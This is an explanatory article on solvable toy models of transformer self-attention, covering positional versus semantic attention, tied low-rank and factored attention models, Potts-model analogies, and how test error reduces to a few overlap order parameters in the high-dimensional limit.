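# Solvable toy models of dot-product self-attention and what they show about how transformers relate words

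## What dot-product attention computes and what it means to solve a model of it

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use dot-product self-attention to relate the words of a text to one another. This operation scores every pair of words, turns the scores into weights, and gives each word a new representation that is a weighted average over the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a machine translation model built around this operation.

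Dot-product attention takes only a few steps of arithmetic, but its effect depends on matrices learned in training. Engineers don't decide in advance whether a word will draw on its neighbour or on a related word twenty places away. One way to find out is to train a network and look inside it. Another, which comes from statistical physics, is to simplify attention until a theorist can calculate the outcome of training.

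### From words to weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) splits "I like cats." into the five tokens "I", "like", "cat", "s" and the full stop. A typical vocabulary holds around 100,000 tokens. Each token has its own embedding, which is a vector of numbers that training adjusts. In the examples below, every word is one token.

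Attention by itself does not use word order, so shuffling the input words only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore need another source of information about order. The original design adds to each embedding $x_i$ a second vector $p_i$, the positional encoding, which depends only on the position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and got nearly identical results when they learned the vectors during training instead.

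Three weight matrices then act on the sum $h_i = x_i + p_i$. They produce a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. Queries and keys serve only for comparison; the values carry the content that passes from one token to another. The whole operation is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

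Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The middle step, the softmax, makes every weight positive and every row of the attention matrix $A$ sum to one. The output $o_i$ is the new vector for token $i$. Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large.

If queries and keys have four entries, the query for "bark" in the sentence "Dogs bark loudly" might have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys for "dogs", "bark" and "loudly". Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights in the row of $A$ for "bark" are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "bark" is 0.67 times the value of "dogs", plus 0.24 times its own value, plus 0.09 times the value of "loudly". The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Raising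 one score by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.72 relative to the others, while adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, "dogs" would have taken 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.67. The effect grows with $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. Vectors with many entries therefore produce large scores, and the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this stalls learning, because small changes to the weight matrices then hardly alter the output, so they added the division.

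Models that predict the next word also apply a causal mask, which removes later tokens from the sum. With the mask, the sum for "bark" would exclude "loudly", and the remaining weights would become 0.73 and 0.27.

A head is one set of query, key and value matrices. The 2017 model ran eight heads in parallel in each attention step, so different heads could pick up different relations between the same words. Its token vectors had 512 entries, and each head's queries and keys had 64. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, and these two steps form a layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to process the source sentence and six more, each with an extra attention step, to write the translation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

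### Position and content

In the sentence "The keys that Anna lost on Monday were in her coat", the word "on" helps to represent "Monday" because it marks the day as the time of the loss. A rule that looks one place back will find it, whatever the words are. That rule is useless for "were", whose subject, "keys", is six places back. A rule that looks for a plural noun in any position would find the subject, and would still work if Anna had lost the keys "on Monday at the station".

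The first rule is an example of positional attention, in which the weight $A_{ij}$ depends only on the positions $i$ and $j$. The second is an example of semantic attention, in which the weight depends on the token vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ and not directly on their positions. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms this way. Its tokens are vectors of random numbers, and nothing in them corresponds to a noun or a plural, so "semantic" means only that the weights change when the vectors change.

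One formula can produce both kinds, which becomes visible when one multiplies out the score. Queries and keys enter it only through the product of their matrices, so with $M = W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_k}$,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M x_j + p_i^\top M p_j .$$

The first term compares the two tokens, the last compares their positions, and the middle terms mix content and position. Attention is positional if training makes $M$ respond mainly to the positional encodings, so that the last term dominates, and semantic if $M$ responds mainly to the embeddings. Training can also produce a mixture, and the architecture alone does not determine which outcome occurs.

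### What training minimises

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a fixed set of examples. A language model's loss is large when it gives low probability to the token that comes next. Toy models of attention often use the squared distance between the output vectors and the correct vectors, and some add a penalty on large weights. The test error is the same kind of measurement on examples not used in training. A network can have a low training loss and a high test error if it has fitted chance patterns in its training set.

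Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. A local minimum is a location from which no small step leads down, and the global minimum is the lowest location overall. Because gradient descent uses only the slope at the current location, it can stop at a local minimum even when a much lower one exists elsewhere.

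Cui and colleagues use a counting task to show that positional and semantic attention can correspond to separate minima of this kind. The network receives a sequence of letters and must output how often each letter occurs in it. For example, A, B, B, C, A, B should give 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. Their network had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward part, and they trained it on 35,000 sequences of 15 letters. In one version, they fixed the weights that carry information about letters into the attention scores at zero. In the other, they did the same to the weights that carry information about positions. After training, they released the frozen weights and trained further, but the weights hardly moved.

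Both versions counted with close to 100% accuracy, but by different methods. In the positional solution, the attention matrix was almost the same for every sequence, so attention only blended the letters and the feed-forward part did the counting. In the semantic solution, attention put extra weight on pairs of identical letters. The experiment establishes that both solutions exist and are stable. It doesn't show which one ordinary training would find, because the freezing steered the network into each of them. It also gives no rule for how the answer depends on the task or the amount of data.

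### Toy, solvable and reverse-engineered

A solvable model can supply a rule of that sort. A toy model deliberately leaves out parts of the real system, for instance all heads but one, or the feed-forward networks. It is solvable if a small set of equations gives its behaviour at large size, including its training loss and test error, without anyone training a network. Researchers then use simulations to check the equations.

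Large size makes the problem easier here. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes ordinary parcels of gas accurately without tracking each molecule. In the model of Cui and colleagues, the number of entries in each token vector and the number of training examples grow together in a fixed ratio. As they grow, the test error varies less from one random training set to the next, and in the limit a formula can give its exact value. Simon and colleagues count solvable models of attention among the promising parts of deep learning theory, but they observe that each such nonlinear toy model captures only a part of how networks learn, and that no common framework yet connects these parts.

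Researchers who reverse-engineer networks also study toy models, and their work is easily confused with solving a model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, examines language models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. The researchers trained the models first, then multiplied out the weight matrices to see which earlier token each head attends to and which next tokens it makes more likely as a result. In a one-layer model, they judged that 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, meaning that they raised the probability of a token that had already appeared. A few heads were mainly positional, including one that attended either to the present token or to the one before it.

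The method also explained particular mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it stores what to attend to and what to output in separate matrices and cannot treat the three words as a unit. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table of a head's effects on the output has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, in that they understand the algorithm but it is far too large to hold in one's head.

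These transformers are toys, but nobody has solved them in the sense used here. Inspecting their weights after training on real text showed what the weights do, but did not predict which heads would form or how much text that would take. A solved model does make predictions of that kind, but solving it requires replacing text with random vectors and the network with something much simpler. Simon and colleagues liken inspecting trained networks to biology and solving simplified models to physics, and expect each to need the other.

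### A magnet as a solved model

A magnet illustrates the reasoning used to solve models of attention, with shorter equations. Iron loses its permanent magnetism when it gets hotter than about 770 °C. The simplest account of this, the Curie–Weiss model, treats the metal as $N$ atoms, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), where every pair of atoms has lower energy when the two agree. There are $2^N$ arrangements, far too many to list, but the energy depends only on the average $m$ of all the +1s and −1s, called the magnetisation.

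Two tendencies compete. Far more arrangements have $m$ near 0 than near +1 or −1, simply because there are more ways to mix ups and downs than to line them up. Aligned arrangements have lower energy, though, and the colder the metal, the more this counts. For very large $N$ one balance between the two outweighs all others, and, as Hohm derives, it satisfies

$$m = \tanh(\beta m),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, in suitable units, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. One can solve this by guessing a value for $m$, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. At $\beta = 0.5$ a guess of 0.5 becomes 0.24, then 0.12, and shrinks to zero. At $\beta = 1.5$ the same guess climbs to 0.64, then 0.74, and settles at 0.86. The value $m = 0$ still satisfies the equation at $\beta = 1.5$, but it no longer describes the state of the metal.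 An equation of this kind can have several solutions, and a further comparison has to pick out the right one.

The magnetisation $m$ is the magnet's order parameter, a single number used to identify which state a system with many parts is in. It is exactly zero up to $\beta = 1$, then grows, reaching about 0.50 at $\beta = 1.1$. The sharp change at $\beta = 1$ is a phase transition, and it is second-order because $m$ rises continuously from zero. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it freezes. A transition is perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many parts. Hohm gives the example of a bucket of water, which holds a finite number of molecules, about $10^{25}$, and so must freeze over a range of temperatures, though one too narrow to notice. A change that stays gradual however large the system becomes is called a crossover.

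Physicists apply this to neural networks by treating the weights as the atoms and the training loss as the energy. The global minimum of the loss then corresponds to the arrangement of lowest energy. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) explain this analogy and warn against taking it literally, since the loss depends on the data and is not a physical energy. They also caution that the right order parameter for when a network starts to learn its own features, and whether there is a sharp transition at that point, vary from model to model, so theorists have to establish both for each one.

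For attention, the usual order parameters are overlaps, which measure how closely the learned weights align with a fixed direction. Cui and colleagues track two. One compares the learned weights with those of the teacher, the function that generated the correct outputs, and is zero when the network has learned nothing about how content matters. The other compares the learned weights with the positional encodings. The amount of training data is analogous to temperature. As the amount of data grows, the global minimum in their model switches abruptly from a positional solution to a semantic one.

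## Choosing what to keep and what to remove

Theorists have to simplify a network before they can calculate whether it will relate words by position or by content, and nearly every simplification removes some relation that full attention could express. The model of Cui and colleagues (journal version published in July 2025) is a good example because it makes most of the common simplifications at once.

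### The tied low-rank model

A sentence in this model is a list of $L$ tokens. Each token $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero, independently of the other tokens. The correct outputs come from the teacher, a network whose weights the theorist picks at random. A second network, the student, trains to imitate the teacher on $n$ example sentences paired with the teacher's outputs.

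The student is a single attention head with one trainable matrix $Q$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,(x_i+p_i)^\top Q Q^\top (x_j+p_j)\right), \qquad f_Q(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j+p_j).$$

The same matrix $Q$ produces both queries and keys, there is no value matrix, and the positional encodings $p_i$ are fixed. The encodings have small norms compared with the token vectors, so they have little direct effect on the output, but they can still influence the attention scores if $Q$ is aligned with them.

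The general definition allows many kinds of teacher. The one that Cui and colleagues study closely mixes two attention matrices:

$$A^\star_{ij} = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x_i^\top Q_\star Q_\star^\top x_j\right) + \omega B_{ij}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j A^\star_{ij}\, x_j .$$

Here $Q_\star$ holds the teacher's weights, which the student has no access to, and $B$ is a fixed table of weights that depends only on positions. The number $\omega$ sets how positional the task is, from purely semantic at 0 to purely positional at 1. In the main example, both $Q$ and $Q_\star$ have a single column, each sentence has two tokens, $p_2 = -p_1$, and the rows of $B$ are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

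Training looks for the $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2d}\,\big\| y(x^\mu) - f_Q(x^\mu) \big\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|Q\|^2 ,$$

the squared distance between the two sets of outputs, summed over the example sentences, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. As $d$ and $n$ grow, theorists hold the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ fixed, along with $L$ and $r$.

When $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, this student cannot match the teacher exactly. At $\omega = 0.3$, the fixed table keeps the teacher's weight between two different tokens in the range 0.12 to 0.82, whereas a single softmax with any non-zero $Q$ comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 on some sentences. The student can only approximate the teacher, either mainly by position or mainly by content.

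### Tied or separate queries and keys

With one column, $Q$ is just a vector, and each token enters the scores through a single number, $z_i = Q \cdot (x_i + p_i)/\sqrt{d}$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the product $z_i z_j$. If the two tokens of a sentence have $z = (2, 1)$, the scores and the resulting weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.73 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}.$$

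The raw scores are always symmetric when the query and key weights are tied. Here, the score between the first and second tokens is 2 in both directions. The attention weights are far from symmetric because the softmax normalises each row separately, and the other score is 4 in the first row but 1 in the second.

This matters for one-way relations. In "Dogs bark", a head that links verbs to their subjects should make "bark" draw on "dogs", but "dogs" doesn't need to draw on "bark". A tied head can imitate this with the numbers above, but only by giving "dogs" a large score with itself. A head with separate queries and keys doesn't need that large score. If "dogs" has query 0 and key 1, and "bark" has query 2 and key 0, then "bark" has a score of 2 with "dogs" and 0 with itself, while "dogs" has a score of 0 with both words and splits its weight evenly between them.

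Tied weights cannot represent some one-way patterns. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a head in which every token should attend to the one before it, with the first token wrapping round to the last. Take three tokens with symmetric scores $s_{ij}$. Token 2 must score token 1 above token 3, so $s_{12} > s_{23}$. Token 3 must score token 2 above token 1, so $s_{23} > s_{13}$. Token 1 must score token 3 above token 2, so $s_{13} > s_{12}$, which contradicts the other two. Lavie and colleagues avoid the problem by training one unrestricted matrix in place of the product of query and key matrices. Tied weights can represent a relation that runs both ways, such as "these two words belong to the same topic", just as well as untied weights can.

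Cui and colleagues tie the weights to simplify the equations, but say this isn't strictly necessary. Their appendix solves the version with separate matrices, where each overlap table has twice as many rows and columns. In simulations, the student with separate matrices needed more data than the tied one before its semantic solution had the lower training loss. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) shows that tying also affects how training proceeds from a random start.

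### Low or extensive rank

With rank one, the score $z_i z_j$ puts the tokens of a sentence in the same order for every token with a positive $z_i$, from the largest $z_j$ to the smallest, and in the reverse order for every token with a negative $z_i$. A preposition could not attend most to its noun while a verb attends most to its subject, unless the noun and the subject are the same kind of word or exact opposites. Separate queries and keys would not lift this restriction, but each further column of $Q$ adds another feature on which tokens can match.

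Theorists accept this because, when the rank $r$ is fixed, a sentence influences the student's attention matrix only through $rL$ numbers, however large $d$ is (two numbers in the main example of Cui and colleagues). These numbers are Gaussian, so averaging over all possible sentences becomes an integral over a few variables.

Cui and colleagues say they restrict their model to low rank mainly for technical reasons, but note that engineers also use low-rank matrices to compress and fine-tune models. They also trained a student with two columns on a teacher with one. Starting one column at the positional encoding and the other at the teacher's weights worked about as well as the better of the two uniform starts, though the results were noisier than for the other variants.

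Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, object that practical transformers use queries and keys about as wide as the token vectors. In the 2017 transformer, however, each head's queries and keys were much narrower. They motivate their own model with the sentence "Max eats chocolate". Understanding it involves knowing what each word means, for instance that Max is a person, and what role it plays, for instance that Max is the subject. The role emerges only from comparing the words with one another.

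One model lets the rank grow in proportion to $d$, which theorists call extensive rank. The number of unknown weights then grows like $d^2$, and so must the number of examples. With $d = 1000$, this model needs millions of examples, whereas a low-rank model needs thousands. There are also too many projections to follow one by one, but theorists can follow the scores instead, because each score is now a sum of very many small contributions and becomes Gaussian.

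### Values and heads

Setting the value matrix to the identity makes each output a weighted average of the token vectors. Such a head can pass a whole token from one place to another, but it cannot pass on only part of it, such as that "keys" is plural but not that keys open doors. A full value matrix would add $d^2$ unknowns, too many for equations that follow a few directions. A low-rank one would be manageable, according to Cui and colleagues, but it would change the size of the outputs and therefore the task. When they added a full trainable value matrix in simulations with $d = 500$, the boundary between positional and semantic solutions barely moved. This is weak evidence that values are unimportant in general, because their teacher passes tokens on unchanged, so a value matrix has little to learn.

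Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, keep identity values and stack several tied layers. They contrast this with Tiberi and colleagues (2024), who trained the values and froze the queries and keys. With the queries and keys frozen, training can change what one word passes to another, but not how strongly the two words attend to each other.

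A single head distributes one unit of weight per token. If "were" depends on both its subject and the word next to it, those two words have to split that unit, and the output blends them. Two heads could each have their own row of weights, one positional and one semantic, but each added head also adds quantities to the equations. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) keeps several heads and uses data with several hidden directions for the heads to learn. Its equations include one overlap for each pair of head and direction, so nine for three heads and three directions, plus further numbers that relate the heads to one another.

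### Softmax or linear attention

Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, scaled by a constant, as weights. In "Dogs bark loudly", the scores for "bark" are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing them by the number of tokens gives linear weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, close to the softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the linear weights to 4, 3.67 and 3.33.

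With linear weights, raising one word's score doesn't lower the weights of the others, so the head can single out one word only if all the other scores happen to be near zero. This makes it harder to represent any relation that requires finding the one word that matters and ignoring the rest. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) built a task of exactly this form in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* to compare the softmax with linear weights and two other alternatives. Their linear rule gives each token a weight of one plus its score, which approximates the softmax for small scores, apart from a rescaling.

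Linear attention is easier to analyze because its output is a polynomial in the token entries, and the average of a polynomial over Gaussian variables can be calculated from their means and covariances. Lu and colleagues (2024) used linear attention to calculate the error of a model that infers a rule from examples in its prompt. Low-rank models with short sentences can keep the softmax and remain solvable, because it acts on only a few numbers.

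### Positions, tokens and the teacher

Fixing the positional encodings in advance removes $Ld$ unknowns and supplies a known direction with which to compare $Q$. It also limits which positional rules the student can express, especially in combination with tying. In the example with $p_2 = -p_1$, suppose the student ignores content, so that $z = (m, -m)$. Each token then has a score of $m^2$ with itself and $-m^2$ with the other token, and gives itself a weight of

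$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2m^2}},$$

which is never below one half. With $m = 0.45$ it is 0.6, as in the table $B$. No value of $m$ produces the rule "attend to the other token", which separate queries and keys could express easily. Lavie and colleagues let the positional encodings vary along with the other weights.

Independent Gaussian tokens are convenient because any weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. The student's and teacher's projections of a token are then two correlated Gaussian numbers, and the overlap between $Q$ and $Q_\star$ determines their correlation. But independence removes everything a network could learn from which words occur together. For example, "Monday" is no more likely after "on" than after "were". There is also no vocabulary, so no word occurs twice, and two random vectors with 1,000 entries typically have a cosine similarity of only about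 0.03. A head that attends to identical letters, like the one in the counting task, would therefore have no repeated tokens to match.

Cui and colleagues show how to relax the assumption that tokens are independent. Each token can come from one of several clusters, which might stand for verbs, pronouns and adjectives, and a token's cluster can depend on those of the other tokens. The equations remain solvable but become much longer. In a simpler simulation, where the two tokens of a sentence shared a random component, the switch from positional to semantic attention seemed to need more data than with independent tokens.

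All relations between words then have to come from the teacher. The teacher provides a correct answer for every sentence and a definite set of weights for the student to recover, so the theorist can measure how much the student has learned by the overlap between their weights. But the semantic part of the teacher is itself a small attention head of the same form as the student. Results from this set-up therefore show how much data it takes to find a relation that attention can express, but not whether the relations in real sentences have that form.

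With a teacher, one can also ask how well any method could possibly do. Troiani et al. and Boncoraglio et al. assume a learner that knows everything about the teacher except the values of its weights. The learner's best prediction is the average over all sets of weights that fit the examples, with each set counted in proportion to its prior probability. No training method can achieve a lower error. Cui et al. analyze the minimum of one particular loss, where the error can be higher.

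### Attention by position alone

In a further simplification, known as factored attention, the attention weights depend only on positions and the values only on the words. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case. Position 5 draws on position 4 equally strongly in every sentence, so the attention weights can encode a rule such as "look one place back" but not "find the plural noun", which depends on the words themselves.

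The task is masked language modelling, in which the network has to predict a hidden word from all the others. For data, Rende and colleagues use a relative of the magnet model. In a Potts model, each of $L$ sites takes one of $C$ colours, where the atoms of the magnet had only up and down. A colour can stand for a word, or for an amino acid in a protein. If $s_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the colour at site $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the energy of a sequence is

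$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\; s_i^\top U s_j ,$$

and a sequence has probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E(s)}$. The symmetric matrix $J$ says how strongly two sites interact, with no site acting on itself, and the symmetric matrix $U$ says how similar two colours are. In the ordinary Potts model $U$ is the identity, so that only equal colours interact. Rende and colleagues generalise it because words, like amino acids, resemble one another to varying degrees.

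Now hide the colour at site $i$. Only the terms that contain $s_i$ affect the guess, and each pair of sites occurs twice in the sum, which cancels the factor of one half. The probability that the hidden colour is $a$ is therefore

$$P(s_i = a \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta \sum_j J_{ij}\,(U s_j)_a\big)}{\sum_c \exp\!\big(\beta \sum_j J_{ij}\,(U s_j)_c\big)} .$$

Suppose there are two colours, $U$ is the identity, and site 2 interacts with site 1 at strength 1 and with site 3 at strength 0.5, where both strengths already include $\beta$. If site 1 is red and site 3 is blue, the exponents are 1 for red and 0.5 for blue, so site 2 is red with probability 0.62.

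Factored attention computes $\sum_j A_{ij} V s_j$, and a final softmax over the colours turns the result into probabilities. This is the same formula, with $A$ in place of $\beta J$ and $V$ in place of $U$. Because attention weights from a softmax are positive and sum to one in each row, the match holds only for interaction matrices with the same properties, up to a common factor that $V$ can absorb.

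Physicists call the recovery of $J$ and $U$ from sample sequences the inverse Potts problem. One established solution, the pseudo-likelihood method, chooses the matrices that make each site's colour as probable as possible given the colours of the other sites. Training factored attention to predict masked words optimises the same objective. Pseudo-likelihood estimates are known to converge to the true interactions as the number of samples grows, so the estimates from factored attention do too.

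Rende and colleagues tested this on 3,000 sequences of 20 sites with 20 colours, which imitate a family of related proteins. An ordinary one-layer transformer recovered $J$ only roughly and did not reach the lowest possible test loss. A three-layer transformer predicted better but had no single attention matrix to compare with $J$. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible loss, trained faster and recovered $J$ perfectly. Making the attention weights depend even partly on content raised the test loss. The data suit factored attention, because the strength of an interaction in a Potts model depends only on the sites. Still, Rende and colleagues cite work on real protein sequences in which a single factored layer performed as well as a deep transformer.

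To calculate the test loss exactly, they simplified once more, replacing colours with Gaussian numbers and fixing $U$ as the identity. Predicting the hidden number $m_i$ from the remaining numbers $m_{\setminus i}$ is then a linear regression with a penalty:

$$\min_{A_i}\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \big(m_i^\mu - A_i \cdot m_{\setminus i}^\mu\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|A_i\|^2 .$$

Here the sequence length $L$ and the number of samples $M$ go to infinity together. With few samples, adding more raises the test loss. The loss peaks at $M = L$, the largest number of samples the model can fit perfectly, noise included, and then falls steadily. Simulations of the regression agree with the formula. Factored attention trained on actual Potts sequences shows the same rise and fall, but with the peak in a different place.

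The regression loss is quadratic, with a single minimum that moves smoothly as samples accumulate, so the peak does not mark a switch from one mechanism to another. An abrupt change of the kind Cui and colleagues found needs two separate minima that swap which is lower. The model also has no semantic solution to switch to, because the weights cannot depend on content.

Cui and colleagues use a close relative of factored attention as a baseline. Its only weights are a freely trainable $L \times L$ matrix that multiplies the sentence. With two tokens, it learns just four numbers from an unlimited supply of examples, so it always converges to the teacher's attention matrix averaged over all sentences. In the limit of large $d$, its test error does not depend on $\alpha$.

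### The models side by side

The table lists the main models by the choices their makers took. None of them includes the feed-forward networks of a full transformer.

| Model | Keeps | Removes | Sends to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Softmax, fixed positional encodings | Separate queries and keys, high rank, values, extra heads | Token dimension and number of examples, in proportion |
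| Rende and colleagues | Positional attention, trained values | Content in the attention weights | Sequence length and number of examples, in proportion |
| Lavie and colleagues | One-way scores, trained embeddings and positions, softmax or linear weights | Causal mask, extra heads | Token dimension first, then sequence length together with the assumed noise |
| Duranthon and colleagues | Softmax or alternatives, a trained value direction, varying length | Trainable queries, positional encodings | Token dimension and number of examples, in proportion |
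| *Specialization of softmax attention heads* | Several softmax heads | Further layers | Token dimension |
| Lu and colleagues | A prompt of worked examples | Softmax | Token dimension, prompt length and amount of data |
| Troiani and colleagues | Several softmax layers | Separate queries and keys, high rank, values | Token dimension and number of examples, in proportion |
| Boncoraglio and colleagues | Several softmax layers, extensive rank | Separate queries and keys, values | Token dimension and rank, with examples growing as the dimension squared |
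| Xu and colleagues | Extensive rank, tied or separate matrices, the course of training | A fixed training set (every step uses a new example) | Token dimension and rank |

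## Reducing a large model to a few numbers

When tokens have dimension 1,000 and the matrix $Q$ has rank one, the tied attention model has 1,000 trainable weights. But as the dimension grows, a few averages over these weights come to determine both the training loss and the test error. A model without attention shows why this is possible.

### A case solvable by hand

Suppose the teacher is a vector $w_\star$ of length 1. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and its label is $y = w_\star \cdot x$. A crude way to learn $w_\star$ from $n$ examples is to average label times input:

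$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} y^\mu x^\mu .$$

Along the direction of $w_\star$, each example contributes $(w_\star \cdot x)^2$, which is 1 on average, so this part of $\hat w$ is close to 1. In any other direction, an example contributes its label times an unrelated Gaussian number. These contributions mostly cancel, and their average has variance $1/n$. That is tiny, but there are $d-1$ such directions, and together they give $\hat w$ an unwanted part with squared length of about $d/n = 1/\alpha$. The squared cosine of the angle between $\hat w$ and the teacher is therefore

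$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which is 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 4$.

The number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ appear only through their ratio $\alpha$. At finite size, the squared cosine still varies by chance from one training set to the next. It typically differs from its mean by about 0.15 with 10 examples in 10 dimensions, but by only about 0.016 with 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. This variation disappears in the limit of large $n$ and $d$. Theorists keep $\alpha$ fixed as they take this limit because the answer would otherwise be trivial. The squared cosine would go to 1 if $n$ grew much faster than $d$, and to 0 if it grew much more slowly.

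*High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) reviews the work that grew out of this limit. In the 1980s and 1990s, most learning theory consisted of worst-case bounds, which hold for any data distribution and show the error falling smoothly as the number of examples grows. Physicists instead calculated the typical error for one specific distribution and found that it could drop abruptly.

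### Why averaging fails for tied attention

The recipe needs a label that changes sign when the input does. In the attention model, the label is a list of vectors, $y_i = \sum_j A^\star_{ij} x_j$. In high dimension, different tokens are almost perpendicular, so one can recover the teacher's attention weights $A^\star_{ij}$ by taking the dot product of $y_i$ with each token. These weights then replace $y$ as the label.

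Reversing the sign of every token in a sentence doesn't change the scores $x_i^\top Q_\star Q_\star^\top x_j$ or the attention weights. The tokens do change sign, so the contributions of a sentence and its sign-reversed copy cancel, and the average of an attention weight times a token is zero for any $Q_\star$. Multiplying each weight by a product of two tokens avoids the cancellation and produces a $d \times d$ matrix from which one can estimate $Q_\star$. But this estimate is not the minimum of the training loss, which Cui and colleagues want to understand.

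The same symmetry makes the minimum hard to analyse. Because $Q$ appears twice in the scores, flipping the sign of all its entries leaves the output unchanged. If the task is purely semantic and the penalty is small, both $Q_\star$ and $-Q_\star$ have a training loss near zero. Their midpoint, $Q = 0$, spreads attention evenly and fits badly. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex, and the standard proofs for such problems rely on convexity.

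### From the weights to the test error

Let $\hat Q$ be the trained weights, with a single column as in the main example, and let the entries of each token have variance $\sigma^2$. The derivation starts with a sentence that was not in the training set.

This sentence affects the student's attention weights only through the projections $z_i = \hat Q \cdot (x_i + p_i)/\sqrt d$, and the teacher's only through $h^\star_i = Q_\star \cdot x_i/\sqrt d$. The remaining $d-2$ directions of each token still appear in the output vectors, but only their lengths affect the error. The difference between the two outputs at position $i$ is

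$$\sum_j \big(A^\star_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\, x_j \;-\; \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j .$$

To get the error, one squares this vector and divides by $d$. The positional encodings have a norm that does not grow with $d$, so their direct contribution vanishes. The dot product of a token with itself, divided by $d$, tends to $\sigma^2$, and that of two different tokens tends to 0. All the cross terms disappear, leaving

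$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i,j} \big( A_{ij}(z) - A^\star_{ij}(h^\star) \big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over new sentences. The test error thus measures how far apart the two attention matrices are.

To take the average, one needs the joint distribution of $z_i$ and $h^\star_i$. Training never used this sentence, so its tokens are independent of $\hat Q$, and the two projections of a token are jointly Gaussian, being weighted sums of the same independent Gaussian numbers. Their means, variances and covariance therefore describe them completely:

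$$q = \frac{\sigma^2 \|\hat Q\|^2}{d}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\sigma^2\, \hat Q \cdot Q_\star}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 \|Q_\star\|^2}{d}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\hat Q \cdot p_i}{\sqrt d} .$$

The student's projection $z_i$ has mean $m_i$ and variance $q$. The teacher's projection has mean 0 and variance $\rho$, and the covariance of the two is $\theta$. Projections of different tokens are independent. (Cui and colleagues divide $m_i$ by $d$ in their main text but by $\sqrt d$ in the appendices. The scores require $\sqrt d$.)

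In the main example, $p_2 = -p_1$, so $m_2 = -m_1$ and one number $m$ describes both. The theorist chose the teacher and therefore knows $\rho$. The test error then depends on the student's weights only through $q$, $\theta$ and $m$, whether there are a thousand weights or a million.

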